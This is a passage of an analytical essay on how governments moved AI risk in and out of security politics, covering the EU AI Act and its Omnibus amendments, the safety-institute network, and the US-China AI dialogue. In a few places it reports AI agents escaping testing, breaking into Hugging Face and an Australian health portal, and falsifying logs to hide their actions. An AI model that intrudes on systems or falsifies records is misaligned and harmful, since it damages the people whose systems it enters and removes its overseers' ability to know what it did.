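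The Act is also a remedy that people can dispute. France, Germany and Italy argued against part of it before it passed. A company can contest the Commission's designation of its model or challenge a fine in court. The Act also gives outsiders a formal role. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which met in November 2026, elected one co-chair from a civil society group and one from a Portuguese AI company.

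The Act's duties are the same for American, Chinese and French models, and Arab48 notes that the requests for information went to Chinese companies too. The Act therefore does not divide companies into friends and enemies, a clear difference from Vance's speech, which referred to authoritarian adversaries.

Virkkunen's comments in autumn 2026 illustrate this way of thinking. Some people in the industry had warned that they could not rule out AI wiping out humanity. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says that such statements may be marketing, but that a company which considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The same argument would apply to a carmaker. Vance also suspected companies of warning for selfish reasons, but he concluded that governments should regulate less.

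The main problem with the label is that the EU had never fully securitized AI risk. Legislators addressed the 2023 warnings in a law they were already writing, before anyone had turned those warnings into emergency measures. This resembles the pre-emptive moves that Bourbeau and Vuori describe, except that the EU largely accepted the warnings instead of rebutting them.

### The turn to competitiveness

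Von der Leyen spoke at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, the same day as Vance. She said that the AI race was far from over and that Europe could still lead it. She defended the AI Act as one set of safe rules in place of 27 national ones, but promised to make it easier to follow and to cut red tape. Her main announcement was InvestAI, a plan to invest €200 billion in AI. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion, and the EU would mobilize the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models.

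That day the Commission also adopted its 2025 work programme, announcing that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. A revised directive on product liability remains and covers software, but it deals with harms such as injury and property damage, so it is little help to someone an algorithm has unfairly rejected for a job.

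In April 2025 the Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan, which mostly covered computing power, data, skills and getting companies to use AI. It included plans for up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a help desk for companies with questions about the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* later mentions seven planned gigafactories, for which the EU is mobilizing around €30 billion, and an estimate that "tech sovereignty" will need at least €500 billion of investment.

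Some of the language about competitiveness is now urgent. Politis' *Κομισιόν* (2026) describes a draft strategy for industrial AI, which warns that Europe risks falling even further behind unless it acts at once. But competitiveness is not a replacement in Hansen's sense, because the measures are investment and advice, and nobody has asked to suspend normal rules for them. Danger also kept a place on the agenda. When EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin in autumn 2026, they heard from the head of Mistral and from Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement.

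### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a larger package to simplify digital rules. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates.

Parliament and the governments changed much of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). They fixed the duties to start on the latest dates proposed, regardless of when the standards appear. They added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had wanted to drop a duty to register systems that fall in a high-risk category but that their providers consider harmless. The EU's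 data protection authorities advised against this, and legislators kept the duty in a simpler form. The proposal would have amended two regulations, on AI and on civil aviation. The final law also amends a third, on machinery, because legislators moved most AI in machines from the AI Act to the machinery rules.

The European Parliament (2026) voted for its own amendments on 26 March and for the agreed text on 16 June. In between, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a dispute about regulated products delayed an agreement expected in late April. The Council, which represents the governments, approved the text on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that publication on 24 July came at the last minute, since the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August. The law entered into force on 27 July, eight months after the proposal.

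| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale before 2 August 2026; no change for others |
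| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe. Legislators kept the timetable for the duties that address the fears of 2023, which apply to the most capable models. They delayed duties concerning discrimination, unreliable software and faulty products, which few people had ever described as threats to survival. The Omnibus therefore did not desecuritize anything, because it was ordinary legislation that changed the deadlines of rules already belonging to ordinary politics.

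### One duty before and after

Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants and first sells it to a private employer in October 2026. From that first sale, the original Act would have required the company to examine its training and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. A national authority could have fined the company up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million for failing to do so.

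Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Omnibus, the company does not have to do any of this in October 2026. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, and even then it does not cover this product unless the company significantly changes the design. The exemption applies to the whole type and model, so because the company sold one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling identical copies indefinitely without additional requirements. However, if the software is intended for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

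A provider of a high-risk system, such as the company, may already check for bias under the AI Act, but does not have to until December 2027. To find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, the company may need data about applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law normally protects. The Omnibus lets it use such data in exceptional cases, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. The company must secure the sensitive data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias.

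European law still forbids employers to discriminate, but a rejected applicant has to find out what the software did before using that protection. The bias checks would have made discrimination less likely, and the withdrawn liability directive would have made it easier to prove.

### The argument over simplification

The case for the delay is mainly practical. The organizations that write technical standards were late, and many member states were late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. Legislators explain in the recitals of the Omnibus that these delays made compliance more burdensome than they had expected and put the start of the duties at risk. Without standards, a company cannot easily tell which test for bias is good enough, and two national authorities might give it different answers. Small companies would find this hardest because they have few lawyers. The legislators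 also insist that the changes do not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. Besides the new ban, it widened the AI Office's powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Companies can ask the Court of Justice to review its decisions.

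Critics see the changes as a retreat. In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions called the wider package, which also touched privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. A year later, Uuk reports, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the AI Act. His newsletter belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the pause in 2023. Critics were suspicious of the technical reasons given for the changes because technology companies and the American government had also wanted lighter rules.

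The Commission has the better argument about the standards. Enforcing a duty that nobody has yet spelled out would have been unfair and probably ineffective. But while late standards justify a later start, they do not justify exempting software that reaches the market in the meantime until its design changes. The original Act already contained this exemption, and legislators extended it to 16 more months of new recruitment and credit software by moving the deadline. Applicants in those months have less protection than the 2024 law promised them, so it is also hard to accept that protection has not fallen.

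### Whether the EU has addressed the original grievance

The label also applies only if the solution meets the original grievances, which is Hansen's test for rearticulation. In the EU, these grievances came from civil society groups, which had worried for years about discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable software, and from scientists, who warned in 2023 about catastrophe.

On the first point, the remedy exists in law, but much of it does not yet apply. The delay differs from silencing because legislators debated it in public for eight months and set new dates that people can hold them to. It will start to look like silencing if they postpone those dates again.

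The EU has done more about the second grievance. Legislators wrote the main dangers scientists had warned about into a binding law, kept the duties when they amended it, and gave the Commission the power to enforce them. The Act also gives scientists an official role through a scientific panel of 60 experts, which includes Yoshua Bengio. According to Uuk, its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had complained that discussions of risk were "excised" from the Paris summit.

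The law does not specify how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Under the Code, each company proposes its own limit, and the AI Office judges whether the company has followed a sensible procedure. Hansen warns that treating a matter as technical can take contestable decisions out of political debate, and this has happened here to some extent. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by an implementing act, a type of decision on which the member states' representatives usually vote. The legislators reasoned that the codes have limited legal effect, but in practice the Code contains most of the rules on loss of control.

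It is also unclear when the Act begins to apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models on the EU market and excludes those used for research and development before release. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they take effect if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and the companies could take the question to court.

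The Act offers some support to both sides. One recital exempts purely internal uses of a model, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that are out of control. If the official's account is right, though, the Commission can act against a model in testing only after it has escaped, whereas the scientists had asked governments to prevent such an escape.

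## Stabilization through technical bodies and a US-China channel

Stabilization is the hardest of Hansen's forms of desecuritization to apply to AI, because it comes from détente. In détente, two hostile blocs accepted each other as legitimate while their conflict continued. This requires two parties who can recognize each other, and an AI system is not such a party. The EU can fine a company whose model escapes, but no government knows how to reassure the model or hold it to a promise.

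The parties therefore have to disagree about AI, and two pairs are plausible. The United States and China are the more obvious pair, since they are rivals who could do each other serious harm. The other pair is the governments that stress AI's risks and those that stress its opportunities. The comparison with détente is loose for this second pair, because Britain and France were never going to go to war over their disagreement. But Vance did speak in Paris as if European rules endangered his country's future, and the two groups still had to find a way to work together.

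### The network of institutes

In November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, a network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm".

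The members' joint tests were modest. In the first, presented at the launch, they tested one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, hallucination and multilingual tasks. By mid-2025 they were testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. The members were mainly interested in method, such as whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same test.

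In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This explanation is thin, because fast development is a reason to measure more quickly but doesn't explain why the network dropped the word "safety". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, treat the decision as one of a series of similar name changes, and the British and American institutes had already renamed themselves.

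In the press release, the British government used "safety" only in the network's old name and did not mention risk. It wrote instead about public trust, which it considers vital for people to adopt AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "the foundation of progress".

The technical work continued. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network completed its first guide for independent evaluators, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British institute AISI. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, log tests, find errors and draw out a model's full abilities. The last of these matters most when testing for dangerous abilities, since an evaluator who prompts a model badly may conclude that it is harmless.

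In a paper for the network, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. This advice suggests that the institutes are still concerned about these old dangers. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision their work will inform. Governments have no common answer to that question, because they never finished the risk thresholds they planned at the Seoul summit in 2024.

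The two groups of governments seem to recognize each other's concerns, at least in part. Those that stress opportunity still take part in testing advanced models, and those that stress risk now present testing as an aid to adoption. Araujo and colleagues foresaw something similar in 2024, when they suggested that institutes combining safety with innovation might appeal to more countries, especially developing ones. The two groups have not settled whether a bad test result should keep a model off the market, and a shared way of measuring models lets them postpone that argument but does not resolve it.

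The network is only a minor case of desecuritization, however. One member, the EU's AI Office, regulates companies, but the network itself has only run tests and written guidance, so little besides its vocabulary could be taken out of security politics. It also has no Chinese member. Araujo and colleagues mention a Chinese AI Safety Network, but they found little sign of government involvement in it. The institutes can therefore ease disagreement between the US and the EU, but not between the US and China.

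### Expert reports, the United Nations and Geneva

The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit, where governments signed a declaration that did not mention risk. Like the first report, it reviews the evidence on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control without recommending policies. Scientists can therefore keep describing a possible catastrophe in an official document, and governments can support the work without committing to any particular measure.

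The United Nations took a similar approach. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize research without prescribing policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other groups. It limited both to non-military uses of AI, which probably made agreement easier but excluded the uses that states are most likely to come into conflict over.

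The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), the Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, told the meeting that AI governance must put people at the centre. Few governments would disagree with this principle, which helps keep them all in the talks but does not resolve their dispute over risk.

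Switzerland will also host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, on 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss government published a broad outline in August 2026 and chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The motto is closer to détente than anything in the Paris programme, because the government treats enthusiasm and caution as equally legitimate and asks neither side to give way. But "trust" is a vaguer word than "safety", since a company can win people's trust by advertising, without the changes to a dangerous model or restrictions on its use that safety would require.

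Some Swiss politicians want more than that. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, argued in a column for inside-it.ch that the summit should lay an international foundation for handling extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous chemical or biological substances. He complained that manufacturers still mostly test their own models, and proposed that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute become an independent examiner of AI, modelled on the Spiez laboratory, which analyses chemical and biological hazards. Governments would negotiate rules for the riskiest systems in Geneva, just as banking rules are negotiated in Basel. Members of every parliamentary group supported a motion for more ambition and money, and the government has recommended that parliament adopt it.

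Andrey's plan would go beyond stabilization, because common rules for extreme risks would be a political remedy and so closer to rearticulation. Under the official motto, the two sides promise only to keep talking.

The American government seems unlikely to accept such rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The UN panel and the safety report prescribe nothing, so he has little to reject in them. They therefore also provide little evidence of whether he recognizes the concerns of governments that want binding limits.

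### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Switzerland on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and finds no substantive agreement in what the two governments published afterwards. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, which Beijing considered another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

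Each delegation had raised a concern that the other refused to take seriously. The governments did agree in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but found them not particularly interested.

The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that many in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to intergovernmental talks. The first exchange took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that a commerce ministry spokesman listed the exchange alongside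 tariff reductions and plans for a trade council and an investment council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main American public voice on the subject.

Grouping AI with tariffs and investment is the best evidence that the two governments stopped treating it as a security issue, but the agreement that followed suggests otherwise. On 25 September, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Governments set up such channels because they fear a crisis, and the full title of ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this one to a nuclear hotline.

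The two governments did not agree on what to call the subject. The same article quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI Dialogue". Trump had coined the new name because he disliked the term "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new name. Chinese officials nevertheless used "AI" in their own text and were still using it in November.

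The disagreement is minor, and the two governments handled it as rivals often do, by letting each side keep its own word. The American choice, "superintelligence", is still odd for a government that wants to calm people down. In debates about catastrophic risk, the word usually means a system far more capable than humans, which many of the scientists fear. Trump meant it as praise, though he later joked that the technology "may be too super", as quoted in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

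### What an incident channel would have to do

The September texts do not define "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

If AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times also quotes, points out that it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not an attack.

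With a working channel, American officials could call and explain the accident, provided that they knew about it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. But Trump had already revoked the main federal reporting duties. Even the company may not have a reliable record, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. The channel would also depend on détente, because Chinese officials would be unlikely to believe the explanation if the two governments assumed the worst of each other.

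There are some signs of greater recognition. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chinese officials had called a similar concern academic in 2024. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, but VOA found no written statement that included this. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

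The American government has done less to address China's complaint. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Beijing objected. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insists that the military understanding has nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

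Stabilization describes this rivalry well. Before the trip, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. In Shenzhen, Xi similarly said that disagreements the two sides cannot settle at once should be "managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating", as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. Neither leader claimed to have solved anything, and either could return to open hostility, for instance when their trade truce comes up for renewal in January.

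The term "desecuritization" fits the rivalry between the US and China much better than it fits the danger from AI itself. The two governments had put little of that danger on their common agenda before 2026, but they now discuss hacking, out-of-control agents and military use, and want a direct line for emergencies. They have calmed their rivalry somewhat by treating AI accidents more like a security matter, which is nearly the reverse of desecuritizing the danger from AI.

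### Whether a calmer dispute protects the existing order

Hansen worries that stabilization can prop up an unjust order. Under the current order in AI, a few companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and two governments have most of the influence over those companies. The network's institutes may strengthen this order when their tests make products look approved even though the testers had no power to reject them.

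The US-China channel has an even narrower membership. Australia is one of the few countries known to have suffered the kind of incident the channel is for, since an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there. But it has no say in what Washington and Beijing will count as such an incident. Australia does belong to the network of institutes, but the network writes testing guides and does not handle emergencies.

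Wæver accepted the conservative side of stabilization because he expected it to give dissidents more room, but it is hard to see a similar benefit here. A few days after the Shenzhen meeting, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Neither needed a US-China dialogue to speak out. The dialogue may even make such demands easier to dismiss, since officials can reply that the two presidents are already dealing with the problem.

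The best reply to Hansen's worry is that quiet technical work survived a change of government. Biden's executive order did not survive it, and the government dialogue with China lapsed until Mythos alarmed Washington and Beijing. The network of institutes, also founded under Biden, kept its American member throughout, and its 2026 guide builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. If the members had kept demanding international limits on dangerous models, the Trump administration might well have left the network.

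It can't be proved that the name change helped the network survive, because nobody knows what Washington would have done without it. The members may also have given up more than the name. In 2024 they promised to suggest solutions to the risks of advanced AI. In 2025 they promised that the science of measurement would keep up with the technology, which is a useful but smaller aim.

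## Whether the move was deliberate or the result of neglect

Between early 2025 and early 2026, governments dropped, renamed or postponed much of their planned work on AI risk, and they rarely explained why. Hansen's forms of desecuritization describe where an issue goes when it leaves security politics, but they don't explain why it leaves.

### Four possible explanations

Theorists disagree about whether anyone can desecuritize an issue on purpose. As Bourbeau and Vuori describe the dispute, Andreas Behnke thinks issues can only fade away, because openly discussing whether something is still a threat may keep alive the possibility of treating it as one. Jaap de Wilde and Faye Donnelly think political actors can actively desecuritize an issue. De Wilde's "desecuritizing actors" evade a warning, get around it or oppose it directly. Donnelly counts symbolic acts as well as speech, so renaming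 an institute would qualify.

De Wilde also lists ways an issue can leave security politics without anyone trying to remove it. Somebody may solve the original problem, institutions may adapt, people may lose interest, or the referent object may disappear. Nobody has solved the problem of controlling advanced AI, and the referent object, humanity, still exists, so only institutional adaptation and a loss of interest could apply.

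These ideas suggest four explanations for what happened to AI risk.

| Explanation | What happened | What we should find if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Officials wanted to end emergency talk about AI | Statements of that aim before the change; objections that officials heard and overruled |
| By-product | Officials wanted investment, votes or an ally's goodwill, and talk of risk got in the way | Money and staff moved to the other goal; decisions that follow lobbying or political events |
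| Neglect | Commitments lapsed although nobody decided to drop them | Tasks that belonged to nobody, missed deadlines, no published reasons |
| Lost audience | The people whose support the warning needed stopped believing it | A shift in opinion before the shift in policy |

A deliberate strategy to desecuritize AI risk is hard to distinguish from a by-product of seeking investment, because a minister who drops the subject to please investors also acts deliberately. The difference is what the minister would have done if the subject had not put investors off. A minister who was only seeking investment would have kept it, whereas one who thought emergency talk was harmful would still have wanted to end it.

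### France before the summit

France is the best-documented case because the summit's organizer, Anne Bouverot, had already co-chaired a government commission that wrote a report on the subject. The commission worked from September 2023 to February 2024, so its members were developing their views while Britain hosted the Bletchley summit. They delivered their report to President Macron in March 2024, and he made Bouverot his special envoy for the next summit.

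The French Artificial Intelligence Commission called its first chapter "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". The commission said people should not be afraid of AI, though it advised vigilance. It mentioned the old fear that the speed of trains would blind passengers. It considered existential threats hypothetical and wrote that these "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

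*Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report Executive Summary* objects that this passage mocks warnings about existential risk without any scientific justification and confuses the extinction statement with another document. The second objection is correct, since the commission described the extinction statement but cited the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause.

In July 2024 Bouverot explained the summit's new name on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She wanted no further voluntary commitments from companies, only a review of the existing ones. She also asked what a summit about frontier models or red teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave) would mean for citizens around the world, and said she would rather discuss how AI can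 help detect cancer. The organizers kept the new name even though, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, it had worried people in the AI safety community.

The clearest argument that France had a strategy is *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Pouget wrote that the French vision "appears at least in part designed to oppose" the American and British securitization of AI. He gave the example of a US executive order that required American computing providers to tell the government when foreigners train powerful models. The French commission saw the order as an attempt to slow foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Macron had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China, so a summit about openness and innovation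 suited him better than one about dangerous capabilities.

Pouget was careful to write "appears". He inferred the aim from the commission's report and French policy, and cited no document setting out a plan. He was a little hard on the commission when he wrote that it largely dismissed extreme risks as hype. Its members wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, and wanted national and international institutions that could respond to new risks.

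Other signs suggest that France did not want to end all work on extreme risk. Bouverot said on the podcast that testing was "a track where we want to continue", and that she was following the work of the safety institutes. A foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) presents the Paris summit as a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul and ends with the words "safety brings trust!" That wording would be odd if everyone involved had agreed to stop talking about safety, though it may have been mere politeness.

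The French government also had commercial reasons to shift attention away from AI risk. Kraus points out that France had itself proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy 18 months later to oppose binding rules for them. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of his party. In 2023 he warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral".

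France therefore changed the summit's subject on purpose, at least partly because its organizers disliked the emphasis on risk. It is less clear how far they were following a strategy against securitization and how far they were simply promoting French industry, and Macron probably saw no need to choose between the two. Bouverot's remark about the "front foot" fits both explanations, since she thought fear of AI was misplaced and also kept people from using it.

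### What DeepSeek can explain

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. Kraus recalls that the release led to record losses for the chip maker Nvidia's shares, and that an influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Colin Shea-Blymyer, the Georgetown researcher who attended the Paris side events, told The Cipher Brief that fear of falling behind China was a "core part" of the diplomatic case for abandoning guardrails.

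But R1 came too late to have caused most of the decisions. France had published the summit's new name by May 2024, and Bouverot had described its main themes by July. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day R1 came out, before investors had reacted to it. DeepSeek may have made the speeches in Paris more urgent, and it gave a better argument to politicians who already wanted to move faster.

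R1 probably also encouraged the French. In 2024 the French commission had argued that the lead of companies such as OpenAI was "not irrecoverable". The model was evidence for this, although the company catching up was Chinese rather than European.

### The United States

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, so he must have decided to do it beforehand, and neglect cannot explain it. It is harder to say what he wanted to get rid of. Shea-Blymyer notes that Trump's own first order on AI, in 2019, covered both competition and safe development, and attributes the later loss of the safety part to the growing market and the "politicization of the concept of AI safety".

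Kraus similarly explains that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship. The suspicion had some basis, since the term can cover misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as biological weapons. A politician who objects to the first three may then distrust anyone who raises the risk of biological weapons.

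Loss of control may have disappeared from American policy mainly as a by-product of a quarrel over bias and speech. The later AI Action Plan supports this reading, because it recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from federal guidance but still called for tests of weapons risks. There is also reason to doubt that Trump had a strategy against emergency talk in general, since his administration often used it about China.

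The international side of American policy looks more like neglect. The Biden administration had promoted a political declaration on military AI and the first major UN resolution on AI, among other efforts. Kraus writes that several of these "seem to have fizzled", or at least lost priority, under Trump. Trump distrusts multilateral bodies, so he may have been content to let them lapse. He did not have to announce anything, since such efforts end without constant attention from officials.

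### The European Commission and Britain

The European Commission was under obvious American pressure. A few days after his inauguration, Trump described European fines on Apple, Google and Meta as "a form of taxation". In February 2025 he issued an executive order with plans for tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that harm American companies. His administration later lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. The Commission withdrew the liability directive in the same month as the order, which may have been a concession.

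But France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election. European politicians had their own reasons for wanting lighter rules, and the Swedish prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act. GZERO's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) connects the summit's change of focus to European leaders' worries that early AI laws had hurt competitiveness. In the same piece, Justin Vaïsse, head of the Paris Peace Forum, said, "We certainly have a right to regulate."

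The EU's later choices are better evidence of motive. Legislators kept the duties on the most capable models, most of which come from American companies, and delayed rules that also burden European firms. If they had mainly wanted to please Washington, they would probably have done the reverse. The delays therefore seem to have come mainly from concern about Europe's own economy, with American pressure as a secondary factor. The record doesn't fit a deliberate strategy of desecuritization, because the Commission never tried to end discussion of catastrophic risk.

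Britain's case is more mixed. According to a UK Government announcement, Michelle Donelan promised at the end of the Seoul summit that Britain would "continue to play the leading role" in the talks on risk thresholds. Her party lost the general election six weeks later. The new Labour government kept the AI Safety Institute and most of its work, but neither the Paris statement nor any later summit declaration contained the thresholds. Kraus adds that the government kept delaying a law on AI but published an AI Opportunities Action Plan.

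The institute's change of name, on the other hand, was clearly deliberate, since a minister announced it in a speech. The announcement came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, so ministers may have wanted to please the Americans. Kraus also recalls that the British had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. This makes it harder to accept the chair's claim that the institute had focused on security from the start, and supports the view that ministers dropped a subject that had become awkward in Washington. But they still spoke about loss of control, which they would be unlikely to do if they had wanted to stop AI risk being discussed as an emergency.

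### What the companies wanted

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to Congress about the danger. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill that would have required the largest developers to take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it by large majorities in August, but the governor vetoed it in September because he thought it could stifle innovation.

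These positions are less contradictory than they look, because the extinction statement imposed no duties, whereas the bill would have. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the commitments companies made in Seoul drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The companies seem to have objected to binding rules much more than to the subject of extreme risk. Mistral, which Cédric O had said the AI Act might kill, later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

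Kraus thinks lobbying has "likely played a role" in the wider shift, and that growing evidence of AI's profitability helped the lobbyists. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. Kraus's judgement seems fair, but lobbying only shows what companies asked for, and ministers who already wanted growth may have needed little persuasion. The French turnaround is the best evidence of influence, because a former minister was arguing for a firm that the president wanted to succeed.

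Companies were also divided. Anthropic's head criticized the Paris summit for doing too little, and Vance accused large firms of supporting safety rules to keep out competitors. Vance was trying to discredit the firms' warnings when several of the firms were already asking for lighter rules.

### Whether the audience stopped listening

Enhager shows in *Spaces of desecuritisation* that the audience, which securitization theorists often equate with the general public, varies with the case. It may be a parliament that has to approve a military operation, the voters, or an allied government. He also argues that audiences take an active part in desecuritization. In the case of AI, the public, legislators and foreign governments may therefore each have reacted differently.

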